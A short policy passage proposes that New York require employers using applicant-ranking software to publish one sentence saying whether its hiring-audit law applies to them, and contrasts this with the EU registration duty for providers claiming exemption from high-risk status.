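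Lawmakers can make it easier to check an organisation's claim that a rule doesn't apply to it, without widening the duties the rule imposes. The EU requires a provider that claims an exemption from high-risk status to register its system, so researchers will be able to count the exemptions and ask about individual ones. New York requires nothing similar from employers that consider themselves outside its audit law for hiring software. It could ask every employer that uses software to rank applicants to publish one sentence saying whether the law applies and why. This would add little work for employers, and researchers could tell whether an employer with no published audit considered itself exempt.
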